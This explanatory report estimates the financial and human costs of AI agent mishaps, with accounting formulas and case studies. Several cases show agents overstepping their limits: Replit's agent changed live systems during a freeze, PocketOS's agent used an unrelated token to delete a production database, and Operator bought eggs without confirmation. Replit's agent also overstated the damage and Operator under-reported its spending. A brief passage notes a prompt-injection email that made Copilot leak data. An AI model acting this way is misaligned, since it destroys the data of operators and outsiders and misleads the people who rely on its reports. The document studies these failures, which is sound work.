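# What AI agent mishaps have cost in money and human harm: the available evidence

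## What counts as an AI agent mishap, and what belongs in its cost?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions towards a goal someone gave it, such as running commands on a computer, buying things or sending messages, with some independence between human checks. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent deletes files or pays invoices itself, so its errors can destroy data, stop a business from trading, or hurt someone who wasn't using it. Some of these errors have caused losses, but nobody has a reliable total, partly because the people who collect cases disagree on what to count.

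### Mishaps and their neighbours

Published definitions of an agent differ mostly in wording. The web article *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy and use tools as needed.

The "degree of autonomy" is hard to define. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, measured it by how much work a system does between points of human involvement. They studied 695 documented incidents and concluded that the same model on the same task can fail differently depending on how its operator has set it up. An engineer who sees only the finished job, instead of approving each command, finds out about a bad command too late to refuse it. The high-autonomy cases included harm to people who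 had never used the agent and actions that nobody could undo. The collection also includes a chatbot that declared its love to a journalist, which a stricter definition would leave out.

A mishap is an unintended harmful action or failure by an agent, with no attacker involved. News stories and databases often cover mishaps alongside attacks, deliberate misuse and bad advice. Suppose a furniture rental firm has an agent managing its orders. If a manager asks the agent to clear out some old test orders and it deletes the live ones as well, that is a mishap. If a stranger hides an instruction in a customer email, and the agent reads it and sends the stranger the customer list, that is an attack. If a dishonest employee has the agent send false invoices, that is deliberate misuse. If the agent tells the manager that a supply contract has no cancellation fee, and the manager cancels and the firm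 is billed $5,000, the loss comes from a person acting on bad advice.

Approval steps make some cases harder to classify. If an agent proposes a deletion and an engineer approves it without reading, the event is still a mishap because the agent carried out the action, but the engineer's approval is one of its causes.

These distinctions matter because a measure that prevents one kind of event may not prevent another. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, separates safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. Security reporting is built around an attacker and a victim, but a mishap has no attacker, and the firm that runs the agent often bears the loss. The distinctions also matter because counts based on different definitions can't be compared. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*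 (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as any event that involves agent use and directly or indirectly causes harm, which covers all four events at the furniture firm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) uses separate labels for cases in which an agent acted and cases in which a person acted on its output.

### Harm that happened and harm that did not

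The most widely shared definition of an incident comes from the OECD report *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Financial loss falls under property, and the definition sets no minimum amount, so an agent's mistaken $40 purchase could qualify. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. The OECD's public catalogue of cases uses the same two definitions, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

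A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but was stopped or happened to do none. Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards. If the furniture firm's agent sends a command to delete the live orders and the database refuses it for lack of permission, that is a near miss. The distinction is not sharp, because if two engineers then spend an afternoon making sure nothing is missing, their time is a small cost.

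A weakness that has only been demonstrated is further from harm. It can help engineers decide what to repair, but it adds nothing to total losses. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, leak data without the user clicking on anything in the message. Kumar and colleagues list this as demonstrated because no source documents harm to a customer. They count harm as realized only when a real party suffered a consequence.

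Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems in use, points out that safeguards may contain a failure before it reaches anyone, while a system that does what its designers intended may still hurt people. For example, an agent that correctly applies a harsh refund policy may leave customers worse off even though it has not malfunctioned.

### Adding up the money

Financial regulators worked out how to cost an operational error before agents arrived, and their rules carry over well. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) lists what a financial firm must add up after a computer incident:

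- lost funds
- replacement software and hardware
- extra staff costs
- penalties under contracts
- redress for customers
- forgone revenue
- communication
- outside advice

The furniture firm's loss does not include ordinary maintenance, insurance premiums, or any later improvements, such as a better backup system bought the week after the mishap. The Basel Committee's *OPE25 Standardised approach*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, has the same three exclusions.

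For agent mishaps the items condense into five parts:

- **D**, property or data destroyed, at the cost of replacing it
- **S**, staff time and outside help for response and repair
- **B**, interrupted business
- **T**, losses to third parties that nobody makes good
- **C**, compensation, contract penalties and fines

Gross loss = D + S + B + T + C

Net loss = gross loss − whatever the parties restored, refunded or recovered

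T has to exclude anything already counted in C. If a customer loses $100 and the firm repays it, the total loss is $100, not $200.

Suppose the furniture firm's agent deletes the live order database at nine in the morning. The firm has a backup from midnight and is trading again by mid-afternoon. All the figures are invented.

| Item in the firm's own accounts | Amount |
|---|---|
| D: records in the backup, at the cost of rebuilding them by hand | $50,000 |
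| S: engineers' time, 30 hours at $80 | $2,400 |
| S: clerks re-entering orders placed since midnight, 30 hours at $30 | $900 |
| S: outside database consultant | $1,200 |
| B: profit on sales lost during the outage | $4,000 |
| C: refunds for late deliveries | $1,500 |
| **Gross loss** | **$60,000** |
| Records restored from the backup | −$50,000 |
| Payment from the insurer | −$3,000 |
| Refund from the company that sold the agent | −$500 |
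| **Net loss** | **$6,500** |

The firm recovered every record in the backup but still lost $6,500. Readers of a news story that ended with "the data was recovered" would think the incident had cost nothing.

The gross loss depends on the accounting convention. The Basel Committee defines a recovery as money or another economic benefit received from a third party, so a firm's own backup does not count. The gross loss includes the cost of the repairs needed to restore the earlier position. Under that rule, the furniture firm's gross loss would be $10,000. Accountants using different conventions could honestly report gross losses that differ by a factor of six, though the net loss would be $6,500 either way. The Committee also lets banks deduct a recovery only once they have received the payment, so the firm's net loss would be $9,500 until the insurer pays.

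The cost also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose the late deliveries cost the firm's customers $2,300 because they had to hire chairs elsewhere, and the firm refunded $1,500. The other $800 is missing from the table, since a firm's books record only what the firm itself bears. Adding that $800 and the $3,500 that the insurer and the seller paid to the firm's $6,500 brings the total cost to $10,800. Uncompensated losses may be common with agents. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a study of how to insure agents, that providers often disclaim liability for consequential damages and leave users to bear them.

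A mishap's cost should not include value that the agent could have affected but didn't. If an agent with access to a $2 million account wrongly pays out $300, the direct loss is $300. Srivastava separates total exposure from loss for this reason.

### Harm without a price

Some consequences of an agent's error are never billed to anyone. The error can lead to a death or an injury, cause distress, damage someone's reputation, or delete the only copies of a family's photographs, which nobody can sell them again. An engineer's lost hour can be valued at the engineer's wage, but no wage applies to the Saturday a traveller spends undoing a wrong booking. Perset and Aranda's definition of an incident covers much of this. It places psychological harm under health, damage to an individual's reputation under rights, and damage to a company's reputation under property, along with financial loss.

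Courts and insurers put sums on deaths and injuries, and those payments belong under compensation. But the amount paid may have little to do with how badly someone was hurt, and a total built from payments would value an injury at zero if the victim never claimed. Srivastava's method therefore gives non-monetary harms their own entries, with severity, reach, duration and reversibility, and never converts them into prices to add to the financial harms. Srivastava concedes that such harms are hard to aggregate, so no single number can rank a mishap that cost $1 million against one that broke a person's leg.

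### Rates and baselines

A count of mishaps shows how often agents go wrong only when it is divided by how much the agents were used, measured in tasks, sessions, hours or deployments. If coding agents had 40 reported deletions in two million tasks and booking agents had 10 in 50,000, the rates would be one in 50,000 and one in 5,000. The booking agents would be ten times as error-prone despite having fewer reports. Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate any failure rate from their registry because it samples public disclosures and does not record how many times agents ran.

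Even a report of zero mishaps needs to include the number of tasks. After *n* independent tasks without a mishap, the highest mishap rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). By Srivastava's figures, 29 tasks without a mishap rule out only rates above one in ten, and ruling out rates above one in a thousand takes 2,995 such tasks.

With a denominator in hand, Srivastava splits the expected loss per task into three factors:

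expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

If the furniture firm's agent fails once in 1,000 tasks, one failure in 20 gets past the safeguards, and the average harm costs $6,500, the expected loss is about 33 cents a task. Near misses cost little, but they belong in this calculation because nobody can estimate the share of failures that get past the safeguards without them. The average can mislead, since a rare disaster is possible even when the expected loss is small. It also does not transfer from one user to another. Xu and colleagues observe that the same write action by an agent may be harmless for an analyst with read-only access, costly for a software company and catastrophic in financial operations. They had no insurance claim histories for agents, and tested their pricing method on simulated customers.

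There remains the question of what the agent added. People delete databases too, and so do badly written scripts. Srivastava defines incremental loss as the loss with the system minus the loss under a stated baseline:

incremental loss = loss with the agent − loss under the baseline

The incremental loss can be negative. If the furniture firm loses $6,500 a year to its agent's errors and used to lose $9,000 a year to its clerks' errors in the same work, the incremental loss is −$2,500. Compared with a simple script that would have lost $500 a year, it is +$6,000. The gross loss is the same in both comparisons, so even a complete list of agent mishaps cannot show whether agents have increased or reduced firms' losses. The agent may not have caused the difference, because the firm may have changed other things in the same year. Srivastava asks for a study design that can support the causal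 claim.

Evidence on actual losses comes in four kinds. Case reports, from journalists or the people affected, can describe a single loss in detail, but they exist only for events that somebody chose to publicise. Incident databases sort many such reports into categories so they can be counted, but don't provide the total amount of agent use, which is needed to calculate a rate. Surveys can cover losses that companies never made public, but they rely on respondents' memories and their own definitions of an incident. Developers' disclosures can draw on activity logs that outsiders never see, though the developer decides what to release.

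## What did the publicised data deletions cost?

Six data deletions blamed on AI agents drew wide attention between July 2025 and October 2026, but nobody has published a monetary loss for any of them. In most cases, an agent reportedly ran a working command on the wrong target, such as a live database or the original files behind a test copy. Public accounts usually record what disappeared, but they less consistently record how much was recovered, how long people went without the data and who did the extra work.

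### Databases that came back

Replit sells a platform on which an AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests, a practice known as vibe coding. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the online software business, was testing it and posting about the trial on social media. He had put the project under a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any changes to the live system that customers use. Fortune reported that the agent changed live systems without permission and deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

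The agent overstated the damage. It said that months of work had been destroyed and that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin recovered the data manually anyway. He told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's account if he had known what he had since learned. A customer who believed the agent might have paid to reconstruct the data unnecessarily. If a clerk earning $30 an hour took ten minutes to re-create each of 2,390 entries, the work would cost about $12,000 (the wage and time are invented).

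Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called it unacceptable. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Masad also said the data was back. Customer and vendor therefore agree that the data was deleted and recovered, but the record counts come from Lemkin's posts. Neither man gave a figure for the hours spent or the money lost. Replit then separated test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback and started work on a planning-only mode. The Basel Committee's supervisory standard for banks excludes the cost of such improvements from the loss.

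The deletion at DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, has a clearer sequence of events. Its operator, Alexey Grigorev, wanted to move another website, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud hosting business. He gave the job to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* recounts that Claude advised keeping the two sites apart, and that Grigorev thought a second setup wasn't worth the cost or the trouble. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that builds or destroys whole arrangements of servers and databases. Terraform relies on a "state file" that lists what already exists. The mishap took four steps:

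1. Grigorev forgot to upload the state file, so the agent started creating duplicates of things that were already there.
2. He stopped the job halfway and had the agent identify the duplicates.
3. He uploaded the state file, expecting the agent to finish removing the duplicates before using it.
4. The agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command on the setup in the file, which included DataTalks.Club.

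*Incident 1424* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, dates the deletion to 26 February 2026. It lists the network, servers, load balancers and database among the things deleted, along with the automated snapshots that Grigorev had counted on as backups. The database held 2.5 years of records. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day.

The title of Grigorev's own write-up, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, is the closest any of the six cases comes to a price, but it gives a percentage without the bill. On a bill of $500 a month, the increase would be $50. If the extra money buys better protection against the next mishap, it isn't part of the loss. The day offline and Grigorev's working time are part of the loss, but neither has a published value. One strength of his account as evidence is that he blamed himself. He wrote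 that he had "over-relied on the AI agent", and he now reviews every plan and runs destructive commands personally.

### PocketOS and the backups that seemed to be gone

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a mismatched login credential. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

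To do that it needed a token, which works like a password for software, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and Crane did not know that it could also delete live data. A single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, deleted the volume in nine seconds with no confirmation step. The volume also held its own backups, and the newest copy Crane could recover was three months old.

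The deletion harmed people who had never used the agent. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected these discrepancies to take weeks to fix. He had also contacted lawyers.

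When Crane posted, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Early coverage was more definite. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage and months of wiped data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its public catalogue, reports the same outage and "significant data loss". But Crane's 30 hours was the time since the deletion, and when he posted, his customers were already working again from the three-month-old backup, with large gaps in their records. The complete outage was therefore shorter than that, but its actual length is not public.

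Railway recovered the data that weekend. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement with the date Monday 27 April. Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), places it on the Sunday, a difference that time zones could explain. Crane said the data was back within 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, found out and stepped in, and Cooper gave ABC the same figure. By then, the rental firms had gone about two days without their recent records.

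On the Tuesday, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not customers have set up their own. The agent had used an old type of API request that also marked the customer's backups for deletion, so they looked unavailable on screen. People who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but API deletions took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

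Crane's Saturday post and Railway's Tuesday post are compatible. Crane reported what he could see, which matched the warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. He left open whether the data was permanently lost. Railway had a commercial interest in announcing a full recovery, while Crane had just urged other customers to reconsider using Railway, so his confirmation of the recovery carries more weight than the company's statement. The correction was slow to spread, and on 30 April Ticong still described the three-month gap without mentioning that Railway had filled it.

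Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Which of them is right affects who ought to pay for the damage. None of these accounts mentions a refund or a settlement.

Because Railway restored the data, the value of what was permanently deleted was close to zero. Crane still lost his Saturday, and the rental firms still had to do emergency work and may have lost rentals. The restoration may also have created some work, because someone had to combine the recovered database with any bookings the firms had taken since Friday. The one dollar figure in Crane's post, $57,000, is for a different event, the deletion of a content management system (the software behind a website), and he gave no source for it.

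### Files on one person's computer

The evidence for the two cases on personal computers is much weaker, with no hosting company to confirm or correct the story. In late 2025 a user of Antigravity, Google's agent-based coding tool, reported on Reddit that the agent had erased an entire drive. The user had wanted it to clear a project's cache, which holds temporary files that a program can make again. The user said the delete command ran on the top level of the drive instead of the project's folder, and recovery software could not restore the images and videos. The user put no price on the loss, which would depend on how many of those files had copies elsewhere.

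In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. The project was software for analysing historical data on stock options. InternetUA's Ukrainian article *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) explains how it happened. The developer had asked the agent to copy the files it needed, correct the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows "junctions", folders that point to another location on the computer. These pointed to the developer's working files.

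While clearing out the old test copy, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them to the originals. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which only some 7,300 were meant to be deleted. It also damaged the project's Git repository, where the version-control program Git keeps earlier versions of files. The index survived but the stored contents did not, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files.

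All of this rests on one person's word, in a Reddit post that is no longer online. TechRadar's first article, Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* all covered the story, and InternetUA drew on Fadilpašić. These articles all go back to the same post, so they count as one piece of evidence. The post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, many of them criticising the developer for skipping basic precautions, such as regularly copying the work to another machine. It is unclear whether the developer got the files back.

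The count of 48,218 files is also a poor measure of financial loss, because some of the files may have been market data that the developer could download again and others may have been months of original code. The size of a deletion in gigabytes is no better. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a large deletion, but 700 GB of software that anyone can reinstall is worth less than one unfinished manuscript.

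### A television season that an agent may not have deleted

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the whole edited second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition due to start on the channel TV4 on 22 November. According to the report, as summarised that morning by Örn (2026) in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, the production company had given an agent access to the server that held the finished material, and the agent had erased the project beyond recovery, along with many hundreds of days of work. TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" and a delay, but said it knew nothing about any AI.

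Doubts appeared the same day, when Euronews ran its headline as a question, *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026). In *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, Landymore (2026) quoted TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, who blamed the "human factor" and a backup that had not worked. Lindqvist denied that an agent had "acted independently", but Landymore noted that this did not rule out AI involvement. TV4 later ruled it out after its own investigation found human error and no AI, as Priestley (2026) reported on 19 October in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

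Outsiders can't check either version, because TV4 investigated its own programme and *Aftonbladet*'s sources are anonymous. But a named executive and a completed investigation are stronger evidence than an anonymous claim about what happened on a server, so the season should stay out of any total for agent mishaps unless better evidence emerges.

This deletion may still be the most expensive of the six. The raw footage survived, but the production company has to edit the season again from the beginning, and TV4 has moved the launch to 2027. Any estimate has to rest on the hundreds of working days lost, the only figure available. At an assumed $400 a day, 300 days would cost $120,000 and 900 days $360,000. Neither total includes TV4's losses from the gap in its autumn schedule.

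### The missing numbers

| Case | Agent's task | What disappeared | What came back | Time to recovery | Stated monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | Building software in a trial of the tool | Data on over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | The data, according to customer and vendor | Not published | |
| Antigravity, late 2025 | Clearing a project's cache | Contents of a drive | Recovery software failed on images and videos | Not published | |
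| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Setting up a second website | Servers, 2.5 years of records and their snapshots | The data | About a day | |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine job in a test copy | Live database, apparently with its backups | The data, according to customer and vendor | About two days | |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Rebuilding a test copy | 48,218 working files and their Git history | Unclear | Unclear | |
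| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | None, according to TV4 | An edited television season | Raw footage survived, the edit did not | Launch moved to 2027 | |

All six cells in the last column are empty. Filling even one of them would take the following quantities:

- The hours that people spent on repairs, and what those hours cost. None of the six cases has a published figure. Crane's full day of rebuilding bookings and the Swedish estimate of hundreds of days come closest.
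- The length of the interruption and the profit lost in each hour of it. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS have approximate recovery times, and no case has a figure for lost profit.
- The number of customers affected and what each of them lost. The counts for SaaStr are of people and companies listed in a database, who may not have noticed anything. PocketOS has not said how many rental firms it serves.
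- The cost of re-creating whatever never came back. This should be near zero for the three restored databases. It is unknown for the two personal computers and for the television season.
- Refunds, legal fees, penalties and settlements, and any money received from insurers or vendors. Nothing is public for any of the cases.

The estimated cost to PocketOS's customers depends heavily on how many there were, and that number is missing. If each customer spent eight hours on emergency work at $25 an hour, or $200 per firm, the total would be $4,000 for 20 customers and $100,000 for 500. Both customer counts fit Crane's description of a small business that serves other small businesses.

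### Recovery and first reports

These losses differed mostly in whether the data could be recovered. The commands at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS were as destructive as the one that emptied a developer's project folder, but both companies got their data back because a copy survived. Both needed their hosting company's help to reach it, and Crane did not know that Railway kept such a copy. Backups also mattered in the case of the television season, even if no agent was involved, because a failed backup turned one mistake into a delay of months. The size of these losses therefore depends largely on the backups and gives little indication of which agent is the most dangerous.

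The loss could have been larger. Without Railway's off-site copies, the rental firms would have lost up to three months of reservations in the nine-second deletion, except for what they could reconstruct from emails and payment records.

In the three cases where a later report revised the first, the first report was the most alarming. SaaStr's data turned out to be recoverable, PocketOS's backups still existed, and TV4's investigation cleared the agent. DataTalks.Club is an exception because Grigorev published after the data was recovered. No follow-up has established what was permanently lost in the two personal-computer cases. Three revisions are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible because people tend to post when data has just vanished and nobody can tell them whether it will return. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, and an estimate of the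 loss based on it would have included three months of reservations that Railway restored that same weekend.

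## Which outages and bad transactions come with figures?

Unlike the publicised deletions, several outages and bad purchases have published figures. Most count hours, orders or computing time, and converting them into money takes assumptions that outsiders can't check. The best-documented price, and also the smallest, is the $31.43 that OpenAI's Operator agent spent on eggs its user had not asked it to buy. The largest count, 6.3 million lost orders at Amazon, has no established link to AI.

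### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to track their spending on Amazon's cloud, went down for about 13 hours in one of the company's two regions (groups of data centres) in mainland China. The Financial Times later traced the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. The Decoder summarises the newspaper's evidence in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment in which the service ran.

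Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) that allowed more than it should have. It said any developer tool or manual command could have caused the same problem, and that no customer had inquired about the interruption.

The two accounts mostly agree. In its published replies, Amazon did not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and it called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. According to the Financial Times, Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and nobody else had to approve the changes. Wang and colleagues also say that Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed the usual two-person sign-off. If that is right, the agent carried out the deletion, but a person's mistake made it possible.

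Amazon's better argument is that Kiro added nothing to the expected loss if engineers with excessive permissions cause such outages just as often without AI. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but settling this would require error rates for comparable work with and without them. Amazon made peer review mandatory only after the outage, and The Decoder thought the timing was awkward for the company's explanation. The change is weak evidence either way, because a second reviewer can catch mistakes by people as well as by agents.

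Amazon employees also told the Financial Times about another outage, which involved the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee described the two outages as small but foreseeable. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder reports a narrower statement from Amazon, that the incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. An internal failure is compatible with the narrower statement, but without a duration or a count it can't be included in a total.

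Even for Cost Explorer, the length of the outage isn't enough to calculate a loss. The tool reports spending and doesn't run customers' systems, so most customers could presumably wait. If 1,000 customers had each wasted 15 minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour, the total would be $15,000 (the three inputs are invented). The absence of inquiries suggests a small loss, although people often wait for an interruption to end without contacting anyone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists AWS customers as the harmed party but does not identify any who lost money.

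### Amazon's lost orders

Amazon's shopping site had larger failures in early March 2026, according to internal documents reported by Business Insider and cited by NDTV. On 2 March, shoppers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The fault led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders across Amazon's marketplaces, and the AI tool Q was one of its triggers. Another outage on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders. According to the documents, it followed a change to the live system made without the formal documentation and approval process.

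Amazon told reporters that the 5 March outage was related to a "software code deployment". Insurance Journal (2026) reported that it began at about 2 p.m. Eastern time and had mostly cleared by 8:16 p.m. Complaints on Downdetector, an outage-reporting website, peaked at about 22,000. Amazon's internal count of lost orders was about 6.3 million, or 286 times that peak. Complaints and orders measure different things, but an outsider could not have come close to the internal figure from the complaints alone.

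Neither the documents, as NDTV describes them, nor Amazon's explanation mentions AI in connection with 5 March. A person may have written the undocumented change, with or without help from an AI tool. The 6.3 million orders therefore don't belong in a count of losses from AI. Including them would raise AI-linked lost orders from 120,000 to 6.42 million.

The argument over the cause began with a weekly operations meeting. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, quoted an internal briefing that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" (wide effects from each fault) and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, added that someone had removed a reference to such changes before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions. Roytburg also cited documents obtained by CNBC in which Dave Treadwell,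 the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said its systems then let the error spread further than it should have. It also noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its original claims.

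The leaked briefing described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, whereas Amazon's reply addressed outages in a single week. The reference may have been removed because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong, and the removal alone doesn't show which. Staff wrote the leaked documents for internal use before the public argument began, so they are less likely to be public relations, but the removed line came from a draft and may have been a guess.

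Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, because by its own account an AI tool's bad advice contributed to the outage. The distinction between bad code and bad advice, which the Amazon cloud newsletter Last Week in AWS mocked, matters for counting because a person acting on bad advice is not an agent mishap. Amazon did not date its one AI-related incident or name the tool. If that incident was the 2 March fault, as seems likely, the 120,000 orders are a loss from AI advice and should be left out of a total for agents' own actions.

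NDTV reports that Amazon's remedy was a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 of the systems that matter most to shoppers, with two people reviewing each change. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both can be true if the reviews apply to every engineer, whatever tools they use.

### What 120,000 orders are worth

Multiplying the lost orders by the price of an average order gives lost sales, which overstate the loss. Amazon didn't have to supply the goods, and some shoppers probably came back the next day. The part of the loss due to AI is:

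loss due to AI = orders × order value × margin × share of shoppers who never came back × AI's share of the blame

The margin is what Amazon would have kept from each sale after paying the costs of that sale, such as goods and delivery. It can be higher than the company's overall profit margin because losing an order doesn't reduce costs like warehouse rent. Only the number of orders in the table comes from a source, and the other figures are assumptions or were calculated using assumptions.

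| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost orders | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Assumed order value | $25 | $50 | $80 |
| Lost sales | $3,000,000 | $6,000,000 | $9,600,000 |
| Assumed margin | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Assumed share of shoppers who never came back | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Lost profit | $30,000 | $300,000 | $2,592,000 |
| Assumed AI share of the blame | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| **Loss due to AI** | **$3,000** | **$150,000** | **$2,592,000** |

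The high estimate is 864 times the low one. Amazon could narrow most of that range from its own records, which show what its orders are worth and which customers returned. The share of the blame accounts for the largest part of the range, a factor of ten, and more data might not settle it. If the fault needed the tool's bad advice, an engineer who didn't check it and a system that let the error spread, then removing any one of them would have prevented the whole loss, and each could fairly be given 100% of the blame. Splitting the blame into shares that add up to 100% is a convention that avoids counting the same dollar three times.

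It is also unclear what "lost orders" means. Amazon couldn't directly count orders that were never placed, so it presumably compared actual sales with expected sales. If its figure already excludes shoppers who returned later, the table deducts them a second time. Without the table's deduction, the three results become $15,000, $300,000 and $2.88 million.

The calculation covers only Amazon's lost profit from sales, not the engineers' time or any refunds for late deliveries. Independent sellers on the site also lost sales, but rival shops probably gained some, so the loss to the whole economy could be smaller than the combined loss to Amazon and its sellers.

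Attributing the wrong outage to AI would change the estimate more than most of these refinements would. With the middle assumptions for order value, margin and returning shoppers, the 5 March outage would have cost Amazon about $15.8 million in profit, compared with $300,000 for the 2 March outage.

### Eggs with a receipt

Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser on its user's behalf, caused a much smaller but much better documented loss. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the journalist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. It found some for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then tried the delivery service Instacart, where Fowler had a saved credit card. He walked away from his computer and learned from a phone alert that Operator had bought eggs. They cost $13.19, and delivery,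 other fees and a tip added $18.24.

Nobody disputes the cause. OpenAI said that Operator made a mistake and fell short of its safeguards, which should have made it ask for confirmation before any purchase. No attacker was involved, and Fowler knew the exact price, $31.43. The net loss is less certain because he received a dozen eggs. If they were worth $5.99 to him, he lost $25.44, plus the time he spent working out what had happened.

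Operator reported a total of $19.68, which was $11.75 too low, probably because Instacart's checkout page hid some of the fees. But in the SaaStr case, Replit's agent exaggerated the damage. An agent's own report of a loss is therefore less reliable than a bank statement or a database log.

In Fowler's test, Operator also told him that he could get an internet plan for $13 a month, when the website was offering a plan $13 cheaper than his current one. He checked the page before switching, so the mistake cost him nothing.

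### Agents that run shops

Shop experiments give agents many more chances to lose money. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claudius priced tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, gave some goods away, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also offered employees a 25% discount even though almost all its customers were employees.

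Claudius also failed to take up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. The missed $85 counts as a loss if the baseline is a human shopkeeper, who would probably have taken the money. Anthropic published a chart of the shop's net value but did not give a total for the losses in the text. The steepest drop came after Claudius bought metal cubes, which it then sold below cost.

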